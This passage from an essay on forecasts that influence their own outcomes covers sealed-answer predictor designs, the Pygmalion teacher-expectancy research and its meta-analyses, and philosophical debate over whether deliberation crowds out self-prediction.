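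In the wheat case, the best forecast for a year in which nobody reads it is 160, but the price goes to 184 whenever growers do read it. The design makes the predictor forecast what would happen if nobody read the answer, so its published forecasts are wrong whenever the audience reacts strongly enough. Sealing an answer also keeps anyone from using it in time, and it might have been an important warning. Sealing fewer answers leaves the predictor with less to learn from. At one forecast a day, sealing one in ten gives about 36 scored answers a year, while sealing one in a thousand gives about one every three years.

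A problem raised in later discussion of the design is that sealing one answer does little if people read nearly the same answer from another copy of the system. Each copy would then be forecasting a world that the others' answers had already changed, and the copies could all end up predicting the bank run and helping to cause it. To prevent this, the developers would have to seal all the copies' answers to a question at once, which is hard if different companies run them.

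A sealed answer can still be useful if the reader knows what it is. Here, 160 is a conditional forecast, the price if growers plant as they had intended. Central banks face a similar choice between conditional and unconditional forecasts, and *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) cites a 2005 comparison by Faust and Leeper of how much the public learns from each. The same paper argues that once a forecast affects decisions, the best forecast depends on how the decision-maker reacts as well as on the cost of errors. Someone deciding how much flour to buy needs 175, the price that will hold, while a minister deciding whether to pay growers to leave land fallow needs 160, the price if nobody does anything. The economist can print both, as long as the bulletin makes clear which is which and the growers plan around 175.

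## How strongly expectations about people change what they do

The growers' reactions to the wheat forecast were invented, and real ones would be hard to measure. Psychologists have had more success measuring a simpler case, in which one person forms an expectation of another. An *expectancy effect* is a change in one person's behaviour or performance caused by another person's expectations of them. Most of the evidence concerns teachers and pupils, partly because researchers can choose at random which pupils a teacher expects to do well and compare their test scores with those of the other pupils.

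### The experiment at Oak School

In 1965 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal and the school principal Lenore Jacobson tested the children of an American elementary school that they called Oak School, where most of the pupils were poor. They told the teachers that the "Harvard Test of Inflected Acquisition" could pick out children who were about to make rapid intellectual progress. In fact it was an ordinary IQ test. The researchers chose about a fifth of the children at random, gave their names to the teachers as likely "spurters", and tested everyone again eight months later. Rosenthal and Jacobson, in *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), reported these average gains in IQ points, with the number of children in brackets:

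| Grade | Children not named | Children named to teachers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 (48) | 27.4 (7) | +15.4 |
| 2 | 7.0 (47) | 16.5 (12) | +9.5 |
| 3 | 5.0 (40) | 5.0 (14) | 0.0 |
| 4 | 2.2 (49) | 5.6 (12) | +3.4 |
| 5 | 17.5 (26) | 17.4 (9) | 0.0 |
| 6 | 10.7 (45) | 10.0 (11) | −0.7 |
| All | 8.4 (255) | 12.2 (65) | +3.8 |

Chance alone would produce an overall difference of 3.8 points about 2% of the time. But nearly all of that difference comes from 19 children in the first two grades, and the most striking figure in the table is based on seven first-graders.

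The results also varied in ways that nobody could explain. On the reasoning part of the test, the named girls gained 17.9 points more than the other girls, while the named boys gained 3.9 fewer than the other boys. Rosenthal then repeated the experiment with Judy Evans in two middle-class schools in the Midwest. There the named boys gained more in reasoning than the other boys, the named girls gained less than the other girls, and neither had an advantage in total IQ. Rosenthal and Jacobson said in a footnote that the reversal showed the Oak School results were not universal. It is at least as likely that some of the differences between boys and girls were due to chance in small groups.

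Critics focused on the IQ test. The educational psychologist Robert Thorndike pointed out that very young children's scores on a written test depend heavily on whether they are willing to try the questions. The youngest children at Oak School had scored surprisingly low the first time, so some of their gain may have come from being more willing to try. The teachers also gave the final test themselves and could have coached the children they had high hopes for. Jussim (2007), in *Teacher Expectations*, lists five named children whose scores rose from 17 to 110, 18 to 122, 133 to 202, 111 to 208 and 113 to 211. Without those five, the difference between the named children and the rest disappears. A child who really had an IQ of 17 would need constant care, so it is far more likely that this child barely attempted the first test.

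### What a correlation of 0.2 means

Researchers ran many similar experiments over the next ten years, in classrooms, laboratories, workplaces and job training programmes. Rosenthal and Donald Rubin reviewed the first 345 in 1978. A self-fulfilling effect had appeared in only about a third of them. Critics said that an effect that fails to appear two times out of three is too unreliable to believe in. Defenders replied that chance alone would have produced a positive result only about 5 percent of the time.

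A small real effect would produce such a record. If a favourable expectation raises scores by a fifth of a standard deviation, and each experiment compares 80 named pupils with 80 others, about 35 percent of the experiments will show a statistically significant gain. The rest will not, because 160 pupils are too few to detect an effect of that size reliably.

According to Jussim, the average effect in the 345 studies was equivalent to a correlation of about 0.30. A correlation runs from 0, when two things are unrelated, to 1, when one predicts the other perfectly. Most people find it hard to picture what 0.30 amounts to, and Rosenthal and Rubin later popularised a simple conversion. Take two groups of equal size, and suppose that half of all the people in them succeed. Then

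success rate = 50% ± half the correlation

A correlation of 0.2 puts the success rates of the two groups 10 points above and below 50 percent, at 60 and 40 percent. A correlation of 0.1 gives 55 and 45 percent. In a class of 30 pupils, where expectations are favourable for 15 and not for the other 15, a correlation of 0.2 means that nine pupils in the first group succeed and six in the second.

The conversion is exact only when the expectation and the outcome each have two values, such as named or not named and pass or fail. Teachers' expectations and test scores usually run along a scale. If we divide pupils at the middle of each scale, a correlation of 0.2 means that about 56 percent of pupils in the upper half for expectations also score in the upper half, against 44 percent of those in the lower half. Experimenters also often report the gap between two groups in standard deviations, the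 usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average. For small effects and groups of equal size, that gap is about twice the correlation, so a correlation of 0.2 is a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations.

### Teachers who already knew the children

Raudenbush (1984), in *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ*, argued that the experiments disagreed because some of them failed to change the teachers' expectations. A teacher who has taught a child for five months already has an opinion of that child and may ignore a researcher's list. In one experiment, by Jose and Cody, 61 percent of the teachers said afterwards that the test information had not led them to expect any improvement.

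Raudenbush combined 18 experiments that measured IQ. The average gap between the named children and the others was 0.11 standard deviations, which is less than two IQ points. Teachers had known the pupils for 0 to 24 weeks before hearing the false information, and the number of weeks accounted for 59 percent of the variation in the results after Raudenbush adjusted for the shape of the relationship. A worked example in the documentation of the statistics package metafor, *Raudenbush (2009)*, reanalyses nearly the same data, counting the two halves of one experiment separately. Its average is 0.08, with a margin of error that includes zero. The estimated effect is 0.41 if the teacher has never met the children, 0.25 after one week, 0.09 after two, and slightly below zero after three or more.

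Raudenbush also tested the critics' explanations. If the original result had come from coaching, the effect should have been larger when the final tester knew which children were on the list. If it had come from poor testing, the effect should have been smaller when children were tested individually instead of in groups. Neither difference appeared consistently across the 18 experiments, though only three of them used individual tests. This counts against coaching as a general explanation, but it doesn't make the five strange scores at Oak School more credible.

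The children's age also mattered, but less simply than the Oak School results had suggested. The effect was larger in grades 1 and 2 than in grades 3 to 6, and then returned in grade 7. Jussim explains that grade 7 was the first year of junior high school in many of the studies, so the effect may depend on children being in an unfamiliar place rather than on their being young. Their teachers would also be meeting them for the first time.

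### Separating influence from accuracy

These experiments all gave teachers false information, which they seldom receive in ordinary life. A teacher usually forms an expectation from past grades and from watching the child work. If the child then does well, the expectation may have helped cause this, or it may just have been accurate.

Lee Jussim, Jacquelynne Eccles and Stephanie Madon tried to separate the two with data on pupils learning mathematics in Michigan. Their method, which other studies of ordinary classrooms share, has four steps:

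1. Record what the pupils had achieved before the teacher took them on, along with other things that might affect their results, such as family background and motivation.
2. Ask the teacher early in the year how well each pupil will do.
3. Measure the pupils' achievement at the end of the year.
4. Compare pupils with the same earlier record, and see whether those the teacher expected more of did better.

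The results in June cannot have caused the expectations in October. Comparing similar pupils is meant to rule out the possibility that both the expectation and the result only reflect how good the pupil already was.

Suppose teachers' expectations have a correlation of 0.6 with results at the end of the year, but only 0.15 among pupils with the same earlier record. Then a quarter of the original link may reflect influence, and the other three quarters reflects accuracy. Jussim gives figures in this range for the research as a whole. The link that remains after step 4 is typically 0.1 to 0.2. Accuracy accounts for between two thirds and three quarters of the link between expectations and achievement, and self-fulfilling expectations account for the rest.

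The method can go wrong when teachers know things about their pupils that the researchers don't. If a girl started to enjoy mathematics over the summer, her teacher might notice it in September although her old test scores do not show it. The teacher would expect more of her, and the analysis would credit the teacher's influence for improvement that came from her new interest. This makes the estimate of a quarter to a third more likely to be too high than too low. It could also be too low, because a pupil's earlier record may include the influence of earlier teachers' expectations, and step 4 removes that influence.

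Grades should be interpreted more cautiously than test scores, because the teacher awards them. Jussim notes that teachers' expectations predict grades better than they predict standardised test scores, even among pupils with similar records, probably because teachers mark the pupils they think well of more generously. Biased marking and the influence of expectations on pupils together explain about half of the link between expectations and grades. A forecaster who also decides whether the forecast came true has the same problem, which is removed if somebody else applies the resolution rule.

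### Do the effects build up?

Merton worried that a false belief about a group of children could shape their whole education. If a teacher's expectation moved a pupil by 0.2 standard deviations each year and the effects did not fade, six successive teachers who made the same mistake would move that pupil by 1.2 standard deviations, enough to take an average pupil to near the top or bottom of the class.

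Jussim and Harber (2005), in *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, reviewed 35 years of research and concluded that self-fulfilling prophecies do occur in classrooms, but are typically small, do not add up much across years or teachers, and may be more likely to fade than to build up. Fading limits the total effect even when every teacher misjudges a pupil in the same way. If half of the accumulated effect wore off each year and each new teacher added 0.2, the total would never exceed 0.4. New teachers may also not repeat the mistake, since each can form a fresh opinion from the pupil's work.

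The effect on some pupils may be much larger than the average effect. Jussim and Harber say that powerful self-fulfilling prophecies may occur selectively among pupils from stigmatised groups. In the Michigan data, as Biggs reports them, the effect for African American pupils was 1.35 standard deviations between the highest and lowest expectations, enough to raise a pupil's predicted grade from a C to a B+. An ordinary difference in expectations would have a smaller effect. If the teacher gave the grade, some of the increase may be generous marking. Effects were also larger for pupils from poorer families and for pupils who had done badly before.

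The Michigan data do not support the idea that prejudice among the teachers in that study was holding these pupils back. On average, the teachers' expectations of Black and white pupils differed by about as much as the pupils' earlier results did, and the same was true of poorer and richer pupils. Biggs explains that teachers underestimated Black pupils no more often than white ones, but an underestimate did more harm when the pupil was Black. He also doubts that a study of Michigan classrooms in the 1950s would have found teachers' expectations to be as accurate on average.

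Biggs and Jussim both report that teachers' overestimates raise pupils' performance more than underestimates lower it. Biggs concludes that self-fulfilling prophecies are most likely to help people who are below average, but Jussim and Harber say it remains unclear whether they do more harm than good. The answer depends on how often teachers make each kind of mistake and how much each kind affects pupils. A small average effect can result from many gains and some serious losses.

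### Instructors and trainees

A superior's expectations can also affect adults. Biggs cites a meta-analysis of several experiments in the Israeli army, in which researchers led instructors to believe that certain trainees were especially promising. Those trainees outperformed the others by 0.86 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, about 81 percent of those trainees would score above the other group's median. The effect is equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.4, or success rates of 70 percent against 30 percent.

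The instructors treated the promising trainees better, and the trainees felt they were getting more than they deserved. They worked harder in return, which explains part of the gain. This could happen even if the trainees did not share the instructor's opinion of them, as long as they noticed the better treatment and wanted to repay it.

We can't safely apply 0.86 to managers in general, because army instructors supervise trainees closely, often meet them as strangers, and can reward or punish them in ways that few office managers can. Someone who has managed the same team for three years is more like the teachers in Raudenbush's data who had known their pupils since the autumn. The army results do show that expectations can have larger effects than those found with IQ tests. A trainee can respond to encouragement with a few weeks of hard work, whereas IQ scores are hard to raise by any means.

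### Do experiments understate or overstate the effect?

Biggs argues that experiments give a lower bound on the effects of beliefs, because experimenters are bad at inducing them. Participants expect researchers to deceive them. In a typical caffeine study, a third of the participants who were given a placebo and told so still believed that they had received caffeine. The press reported the Oak School experiment widely, and *Time*'s *Teachers Blooming by Deception* explained that the names had been chosen at random. Teachers may therefore have become suspicious of any list of promising children from a visiting psychologist.

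Biggs's best support comes from research on placebos, where stronger belief went with a larger effect in two cases. In ordinary clinical trials, patients know they may be getting a dummy treatment, and the placebo reduces pain by about 0.27 standard deviations. In experiments where researchers tell patients they are getting an effective painkiller, the reduction is 0.85. Biggs also describes an operation for angina that relieved pain impressively when enthusiastic surgeons first introduced it. Later tests with sham surgery showed that the operation had no physical benefit, but the sham surgery relieved less pain than the enthusiastic surgeons had.

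The same reasoning would raise the estimate for teachers. If only 39 percent of the teachers in all 18 of Raudenbush's experiments had believed the researchers, as in Jose and Cody's experiment, and only those teachers had affected their pupils, the average effect of 0.11 would imply an effect of about 0.28 on the believers' pupils. Biggs estimates 0.32 under the most favourable conditions, when the researchers reached teachers at the start of the year. An effect of that size puts 63 percent of the named children above the middle of the other group.

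Publication bias pushes in the opposite direction. Researchers and journals prefer to publish positive results, so published studies tend to exaggerate effects. The distortion is usually worst among small studies, because a small study reaches statistical significance only if its result happens to be large. Raudenbush found that larger samples tended to produce smaller effects, which is a warning sign of this bias. When he combined the experiments, giving more weight to the larger ones, he found no overall effect.

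The four most precise results in metafor's data are 0.07, −0.06, −0.02 and 0.03, which average almost zero, and the four least precise are 1.18, 0.26, 0.54 and 0.23, which average 0.55. But three of the four least precise results came from teachers who had never met the children, whereas all the teachers behind the four most precise had known them for at least two weeks. The small studies may have found large effects because unsuccessful ones went unpublished, or because a small study can more easily reach its teachers before term begins.

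The five results from teachers who had never met the children can partly separate the two explanations. The most precise of them is 0.27 and the next most precise is 0.18, while the other three are 0.26, 0.54 and 1.18. The effect therefore still appears in the larger studies, but it looks nearer to 0.2 than to 0.4. Five results, one of them from a study that did not assign children at random, are not enough to settle the question.

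Publication bias probably cannot explain the whole effect. If expectations had no influence and one study in twenty succeeded by luck, Rosenthal and Rubin's roughly 115 successes would have required 2,300 studies, more than 1,900 of them unpublished. Fewer studies would have been needed if researchers had tried several analyses and reported the best, which was easy to do before researchers commonly registered their analysis plans in advance. The experiments in Raudenbush's review date from 1966 to 1974, long before then.

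Biggs and his critics are also estimating different things. He is asking how much a belief would change behaviour if people fully held it, while publication bias concerns whether researchers correctly measured the effect of even a weakly held one. Classroom studies without deception help here because the teachers really hold their expectations, and these studies typically find effects of 0.1 to 0.2. In his chapter *The Once Raging and Still Smoldering Pygmalion Controversy*, Jussim observes that the two sides are not far apart on the facts, at least about IQ. The critics put the effect at zero, and the advocates' own evidence has never consistently shown a correlation much above 0.2.

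Researchers have also tried to raise teachers' expectations openly instead of by deception. *The effects of teacher expectation interventions on teachers' expectations and student achievement*, a review of 19 such programmes, distinguishes programmes that change how teachers behave, programmes that make them aware of expectancy effects, and programmes that address the beliefs behind their expectations. These programmes avoid the problem of suspicion. But better teaching may raise a pupil's scores whatever the teacher expects, so if a programme that changes teachers' behaviour succeeds, that would not show that higher expectations caused the gain.

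### From classrooms to public forecasts

A teacher who expects a lot of a pupil has many chances to make that expectation come true. Jussim describes how teachers hold such pupils to higher standards, give them more chances to master difficult material, and are warmer towards them, day after day for a school year. This can affect pupils who never hear the expectation. A public forecast reaches people only once or a few times, usually from somebody with no power over them, and they decide how to respond. The effect of 0.2 for teachers' expectations is therefore no reason to expect the same effect from a forecast of wheat prices or election results.

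Public forecasts can also set off chain reactions, such as bank runs, whereas a teacher's good opinion of one child seldom spreads. The experiments were also designed to find self-fulfilling prophecies. Because they planted only good news, they could not measure whether a warning can prevent the outcome it predicts, for example by prompting a teacher to arrange extra lessons for a child who is likely to fail.

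Whether a small effect matters depends on what the forecast is about. Suppose a teacher's confidence raises a pupil's expected score by 0.2 standard deviations. This would raise the chance of passing an examination from 50 to 58 percent for one pupil, but only from 97.7 to 98.6 percent for another. A forecast that the second pupil would pass is merely influential for most purposes, although the effect on the expected score is the same for both pupils.

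Forecasts of averages are more sensitive to small effects. Suppose an education ministry forecasts the average score of 10,000 pupils, and the announcement raises every pupil's score by 0.1. Good and bad luck nearly cancel out across so many pupils, so the average is uncertain by only about 0.01. Unless something else affects all the pupils at once, such as a harder paper, the shift is ten times the uncertainty, and a forecast that would have been almost exactly right will miss. An effect too small for a teacher to notice in any one child can therefore determine whether a forecast about a whole population comes true, provided that people react in the same direction.

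The distinction between accuracy and influence applies even to bank runs. In the American research that Biggs reviews, runs did force sound banks to suspend withdrawals. One estimate is that the deposit insurance some states had in the 1920s halved the number of suspensions due to runs, although those were a small share of all suspensions. But there is little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks. In the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting of Merton's story, the banks that failed had already been in worse condition than those that survived.

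Biggs says the solvent banks survived because they kept the confidence of large depositors, who knew more about the banks' finances. Similarly, teachers who had already taught their pupils for months took little notice of the researchers' list. A forecast seems to have most influence on people who have little other information. If so, the first forecast about something new would have more influence than the tenth, and a forecast about a stranger would have more than one about a colleague. The source of the forecast matters too. Jussim says that diagnostic labels such as "learning disabled" often shape teachers' expectations strongly, presumably because they seem more scientific than a stereotype, though many of the children have been mislabelled.

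A music experiment by Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts, which Biggs also describes, resembles a public forecast more closely than classroom experiments do. Visitors to a website could listen to songs by real bands, see how many times others had downloaded each one, and download any they liked. Partway through, the researchers reversed the ranking, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular and vice versa. Visitors then downloaded more of the previously unpopular songs and fewer of the former favourites. As more people listened, though, the very best songs slowly climbed back up the list.

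## Forecasting your own choice

In most of the cases so far, one person made a forecast and other people reacted to it, but when people forecast their own behaviour, the forecaster and the responsive agent are the same person. Merton's student, who worries himself into failing an examination, is an example, although he never decides to fail. The situation is stranger when the forecaster is still making a decision. Suppose Ana is choosing between hiking on Saturday and painting her kitchen, and a friend asks how likely she is to go hiking. She has hiked on about 70 percent of her free Saturdays, so she could answer 70 percent. She could also settle the question by deciding what to do.

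An *option-credence* is the probability a person gives to an act while she is deciding whether to do it. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that people have no use for such probabilities. Isaac Levi came to a similar view and coined its slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak thesis, that a person who is choosing does not give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1, from a strong thesis, that she does not give them any probabilities at all.

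The weak thesis is easy to accept, because Ana has little left to decide once she is certain that she will hike. The strong thesis is more surprising. Levi lets Ana assign a probability to what she will do next month, just as she can to what her neighbour will do. So on Wednesday she can think she is 70 percent likely to hike on Saturday, but on Saturday morning, while she is choosing, she should assign no probability to hiking. Rabinowicz finds the loss of that probability puzzling, because Ana still remembers all the evidence she had on Wednesday and has learned nothing that undermines it.

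### The argument from betting

The best-known argument for the strong thesis starts from how decision theorists measure probability. If Ana will pay up to 3 for a bet that returns 10 when it rains, her probability of rain is 30 percent. Only the ratio of the price to the prize matters, so a bet at 6 for a prize of 20 should be equally acceptable to her.

Suppose hiking is worth 10 to Ana and painting is worth 9, in the same units as the bets, and somebody offers her a bet that she will paint. If the bet has a net gain of 2 when she paints, taking it and painting is worth 11 to her, so she does both.

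| Price of the bet | Prize if she paints | Price ÷ prize | Net gain | Value of painting with the bet | Does she take it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 67% | 2 | 11 | yes |
| 38 | 40 | 95% | 2 | 11 | yes |
| 1 | 1.5 | 67% | 0.5 | 9.5 | no |

If these bets worked like bets on rain, accepting the bet at 38 would mean that she thinks painting at least 95 percent likely, and refusing the bet at 1 would mean that she thinks it less than 67 percent likely. But she accepts any bet with a net gain above 1, because she prefers hiking by 1. We can therefore infer her payoffs from her choices, but not how likely she was to paint. Liu and Price (2019) explain in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that a bet on your own present act simply adds a sum to the value of that act.

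Rabinowicz objects that this reasoning assumes Ana is certain to paint if she takes the bet. Suppose she has a one in ten chance of going hiking anyway, out of habit. If she has paid 38 for the bet, hiking then leaves her with 10 − 38 = −28. Taking the bet is worth 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × (−28) = 7.1 on average, which is less than the 10 she gets by refusing it and hiking. If she has paid only 4, the average is 10.5 and the bet is still worth taking. So the price matters once she has any doubt that she will paint. To remove the doubt, she would have to be certain that she will do whatever is best for her, and the weak thesis rules out that certainty if she can work out what is best.

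The argument doesn't need this certainty. Before anyone offers the bet, Ana will probably hike, and afterwards she will probably paint, so the offer has changed the probability it was supposed to measure. Rabinowicz replies that the same reasoning would rule out probabilities for acts in the distant future, since a large enough prize for painting next year would change her plans for next year too. A defender could imagine that Ana forgets a bet about next year as soon as she takes it, so that it can't influence her later, whereas she has no time to forget a bet on a choice she is making now.

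Rabinowicz accepts that result but takes it as a reason to stop identifying probabilities with betting rates. A thermometer that warms a drop of water gives a false reading, but the drop still had a temperature before it was measured. In 2002 the philosopher James Joyce likewise agreed that wagers can't elicit option-credences in the usual way, but thought this showed only that these credences are hard to measure.

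Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that could measure them. Ana agrees on a price for a bet on painting with a prize of 10, but does not know whether she will have to buy the bet or sell it. If she has no idea which, the agreement gives her no motive to paint or to hike. Suppose she thinks she is 20 percent likely to paint. At a price of 3 she would lose 1 on average as a buyer, and at a price of 1 she would lose 1 on average as a seller. She expects no loss in either role only if the price is 2. If she judges the agreement by whichever role is worse for her, she will therefore accept only 2, which is 20 percent of the prize. Rabinowicz concedes that such complete ignorance is very rare. Any hint that she was more likely to be the buyer would give her a reason to paint.

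### Levi's argument and his reply

Levi's own argument is about a bet on the act Ana prefers. Suppose the bet pays 6 if she hikes. At any price below 6, hiking with the bet is better for her than hiking without it, and at exactly 6 she loses nothing. The highest price she would pay therefore equals the prize, so her probability of hiking is 1. She is then certain that she will not paint, and by the weak thesis painting was never among her options. The same would happen in every choice, so only the best acts would count as options, and the advice to choose the best option would never rule anything out. Levi avoids this by denying that Ana has option-credences.

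Rabinowicz replies that being willing to do two things together does not make someone willing to do one of them alone. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may want to change lanes and accelerate, but if he doubts that he will change lanes, he should not accelerate.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answers that the doubt has no place in his example. Ana controls both the hike and the bet, so she can simply choose to hike and take the bet. If she wonders whether she will really hike, she is treating the hike as something that may or may not happen to her, and she has stopped deliberating about it. He adds that Rabinowicz has misdescribed his conclusion. Levi thinks Ana could coherently have option-credences, but they would be "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned", because she should not use them to work out which act is best.

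This is a much weaker claim than the slogan suggests, and most critics accept at least part of it. The value of hiking depends on what would happen if Ana hiked, given things like the weather and the state of her knees. Her record of 70 percent should not be part of that calculation. Joyce says that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always a fallacy. *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, a blog post on the debate, points out an exception. If Ana enjoys surprising herself, the fact that she will probably hike is a good reason for her to paint.

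Rabinowicz thinks that option-credences have uses outside that sum. If Ana knows that she almost never paints, and painting doesn't look attractive, she need not spend long considering it. Option-credences can also explain why some decisions are unstable. In the puzzle Death in Damascus, a man learns that Death will come for him tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo, and that Death chose the city by reliably predicting where the man would be. The more he inclines towards Aleppo, the more likely Death is to be waiting there, and the better Damascus looks. When he starts to favour Damascus, Aleppo looks better. Each time he forecasts his own choice, the forecast makes that choice less likely. If the cities are otherwise alike, one will look better than the other unless he thinks he is equally likely to choose either.

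Levi applies his thesis to Newcomb's problem, in which you can take a closed box alone or together with a second box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Some decision theories require you to assign a probability to the million being there. Suppose you say 40 percent, and the predictor is right 99 percent of the time whichever forecast it makes. Then your probability of taking only the closed box has to be 0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.01, or about 40 percent, and that is an option-credence. Levi concludes that such cases are not proper decision problems. This is a drastic conclusion to draw from a thesis about useless probabilities, and anyone who thinks that Newcomb's chooser faces a real choice will see it as a reason to reject the thesis.

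### Hájek's objections and the defence from transparency

Hájek (2016) makes the most thorough attack on the thesis in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*. He sorts the arguments for it into those about agency, vacuity, betting and decision theory. Levi's worry that the principles of choice would rule nothing out concerns vacuity. Spohn's claim that option-credences play no part in choosing concerns decision theory, and Hájek answers that they have many possible theoretical roles. The agency arguments hold that people who predict their own choices treat those choices as outside their control. Hájek replies that a bookie can predict someone's behaviour without denying that the person is free to choose, so it is unclear why people would deny their own freedom by making the same prediction.

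He also argues that the thesis would leave gaps in people's beliefs well beyond the act itself. *Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price, 2019) quotes his example of choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, when his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has no probability for going to Iraq, he can't have one for her worrying either. The same holds if the connection is looser. Suppose he thinks she is 90 percent likely to worry if he goes to Iraq and 10 percent likely if he goes to Italy. If he also thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she will worry, his probability for going to Iraq must be (50 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10), or 50 percent.

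This objection is the most troublesome for a forecaster. If it holds, a company deciding whether to cut its prices cannot forecast its sales, its profits or its competitors' response until it has decided. It can still forecast its sales if it cuts prices and its sales if it does not, and it needs these conditional forecasts to make its decision. Ramsey, whose work from the 1920s is the source of the betting approach, noted that people can have a degree of belief in what will follow an act without any definite belief about whether they will do it.

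Liu and Price think that the gaps are harmless because all thinking takes time. Suppose Miss Marple is 75 percent confident that the butler did it. At lunch she learns something relevant, and she spends the afternoon working out what it means. During that time, it would be misleading to say that she is still 75 percent confident, but she has not yet reached a new figure. On this view, Ana has no probability for hiking on Saturday morning because she is still revising it.

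Their main argument is about *transparency*, an idea they take from the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks Ana whether she believes it is raining, she answers by looking out of the window to see whether it is, rather than by examining her mind. Likewise, if someone asks what she is going to do this morning, she thinks about the reasons for hiking and for painting and does not consult her record. We usually learn what someone will do from evidence about that person, but while Ana is deciding, she learns what she will do by deciding. Liu and Price illustrate this with the owner of a bed and breakfast who asks a guest whether he will have toast, and then whether he expects to order toast today. To the guest, the second question is just the first one repeated.

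Liu and Price admit that a phone in the guest's pocket could still predict his order from his past breakfasts, which shows how much of the dispute is about words. Ana has no option-credence on Saturday morning if a credence is whatever guides a person's bets, but she has one if a credence can also be a remembered figure that she has set aside for the moment. The facts about Ana are the same either way. Hájek also uses "agent" differently from Liu and Price if only one side would count the phone as part of the guest.

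Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same terms, such as whether Newcomb's problem is a real choice and whether Ana is entitled to ignore her record when she decides. The question about Ana matters little for a Saturday hike but a good deal for anything difficult.

### Intentions that make themselves true

Joyce argues for keeping option-credences because they help explain how a decision causes an act, even though they don't help anyone choose. In his model, if hiking and painting look equally good to Ana at first, she begins about equally confident that she will decide to do each. As she notices that hiking would be better, she grows more confident that she will decide to hike, and once she is certain, she has decided.

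Believing something because it would be good is normally wishful thinking. Joyce thinks it isn't here, drawing on the philosopher David Velleman's idea that intentions are or involve beliefs that make themselves true. If Ana becomes sure that she will hike, she will hike, and if she becomes sure that she will paint, she will paint. Whichever belief she forms will provide its own evidence. Velleman calls this *epistemic freedom*, and it explains how a person can be justified in saying "I'm going hiking" without consulting any records. He also suggests that such beliefs tend to come true because people want their own behaviour to make sense to them, so they lean towards doing what they already expect to do.

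Such an intention fits Biggs's steps for a self-fulfilling prophecy, except that the belief is about the person who holds it, and she need not be mistaken about what causes the outcome. Ana knows that her decision will cause her to hike.

Ramsey would not have called her intention a belief. Philosophers usually explain the difference with Elizabeth Anscombe's comparison between a man's shopping list and a detective's record of what the man puts in his basket. If the list says butter and the basket holds margarine, the man has made a mistake in his shopping, but if the detective's record says butter, the mistake is in the record. A belief is like the record, which ought to match the basket, and an intention is like the list. Liu and Price regard the difference between Ramsey's description and Joyce's as largely terminological, since Ramsey and Joyce both think that a person can decide without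 first asking what the evidence suggests she will do, a view Joyce calls the evidential autonomy thesis.

The thesis is most plausible when deciding to do something is enough to get it done. Joyce assumes that deciding is enough, which is nearly true of a short walk. But a person can sincerely resolve to give up smoking and still be smoking a month later.

### Difficult resolutions

In *Deliberation and prediction* (2016), Vavova thinks that critics of the crowding-out thesis have overlooked such cases. In an example she takes from the philosopher Berislav Marušić, a woman who has kept about 30 percent of her past resolutions to exercise is thinking of running a marathon. If she believes that she will stick to the training, she believes it against the evidence. If she believes that she will probably give up, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run the marathon. Vavova doesn't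 want to conclude that people should never resolve to do anything difficult.

Vavova compares this with a woman who would certainly do the training but needs a place in the race, which organisers award by lottery. Her chance of getting one is also 30 percent, so a bookie would offer the same odds on both women. But only the runner with the bad record can affect her chance. If she regards her training as a lottery, Vavova argues, she makes a factual mistake, because whether she keeps training is up to her. She may also cause her own failure.

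Vavova therefore takes the middle position that deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't crowd it out. The runner can still learn from the record that the training will be hard. A smoker who takes seriously how often people fail to quit can find support and pick a better time, rather than trying alone in the most stressful month of the year. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) likewise accepts part of the worry that people who plan around their own likely choices are avoiding responsibility for them, but argues that self-prediction can sometimes have a place in deciding.

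It is less clear what probability the runner should have. Vavova suggests that her confidence might be higher than 30 percent because the outcome is up to her, or that she might stay at 30 percent but treat that figure as less reliable than the odds in the lottery. The second suggestion is more plausible. If her record is a good guide, a hundred runners like her who each said 60 percent would have an average squared error of 0.30, while the bookie, saying 30 percent for each of them, would have 0.21. The runners' freedom to choose does not narrow this gap unless more of them keep training than the record predicts. But a record compiled from half-hearted New Year resolutions may be a poor guide to what a woman who has just hired a coach will do.

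The people around her have a related problem. Vavova discusses how to advise women who want to become philosophers, given an estimate that women held 16.6 percent of full-time philosophy jobs. A teacher who dwells on the odds may discourage a student who would have succeeded, but hiding them leaves her unprepared. Part of the answer is to give her the figures and explain what seems to change them.

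### When confidence changes the chance of success

The runner's belief may also affect how she performs after she has decided. The psychologist and philosopher William James described a climber in the Alps who can escape from a ledge only by making a dangerous leap. He will probably manage it if he is confident, but he will fall if he broods over the danger until he is exhausted and then jumps in despair. James concluded that the climber would be wise to believe what he wants to be true, since the belief helps make it true.

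Hilary Greaves gave an exact version of the case in *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013). A man is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence. If he is 90 percent confident, he has a 90 percent chance. In the terms used for the wheat forecast, the reaction function lies along the diagonal, so every forecast he could make is self-consistent. Telling him to match his confidence to his chance doesn't help, because the two match whatever he believes.

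He could try to choose the belief that will be most accurate. Let x be his confidence. He succeeds with probability x, and his squared error is then (1 − x)². He fails with probability 1 − x, and his squared error is then x². His expected squared error is

x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x² = x(1 − x)

This is 0.25 if he is 50 percent confident, 0.09 if he is either 10 or 90 percent confident, and zero if he is certain that he will succeed or certain that he will fail. He therefore can't choose between those two certainties on accuracy alone. His wish to reach the other side is a reason to believe he will succeed, but it is a practical reason and not evidence.

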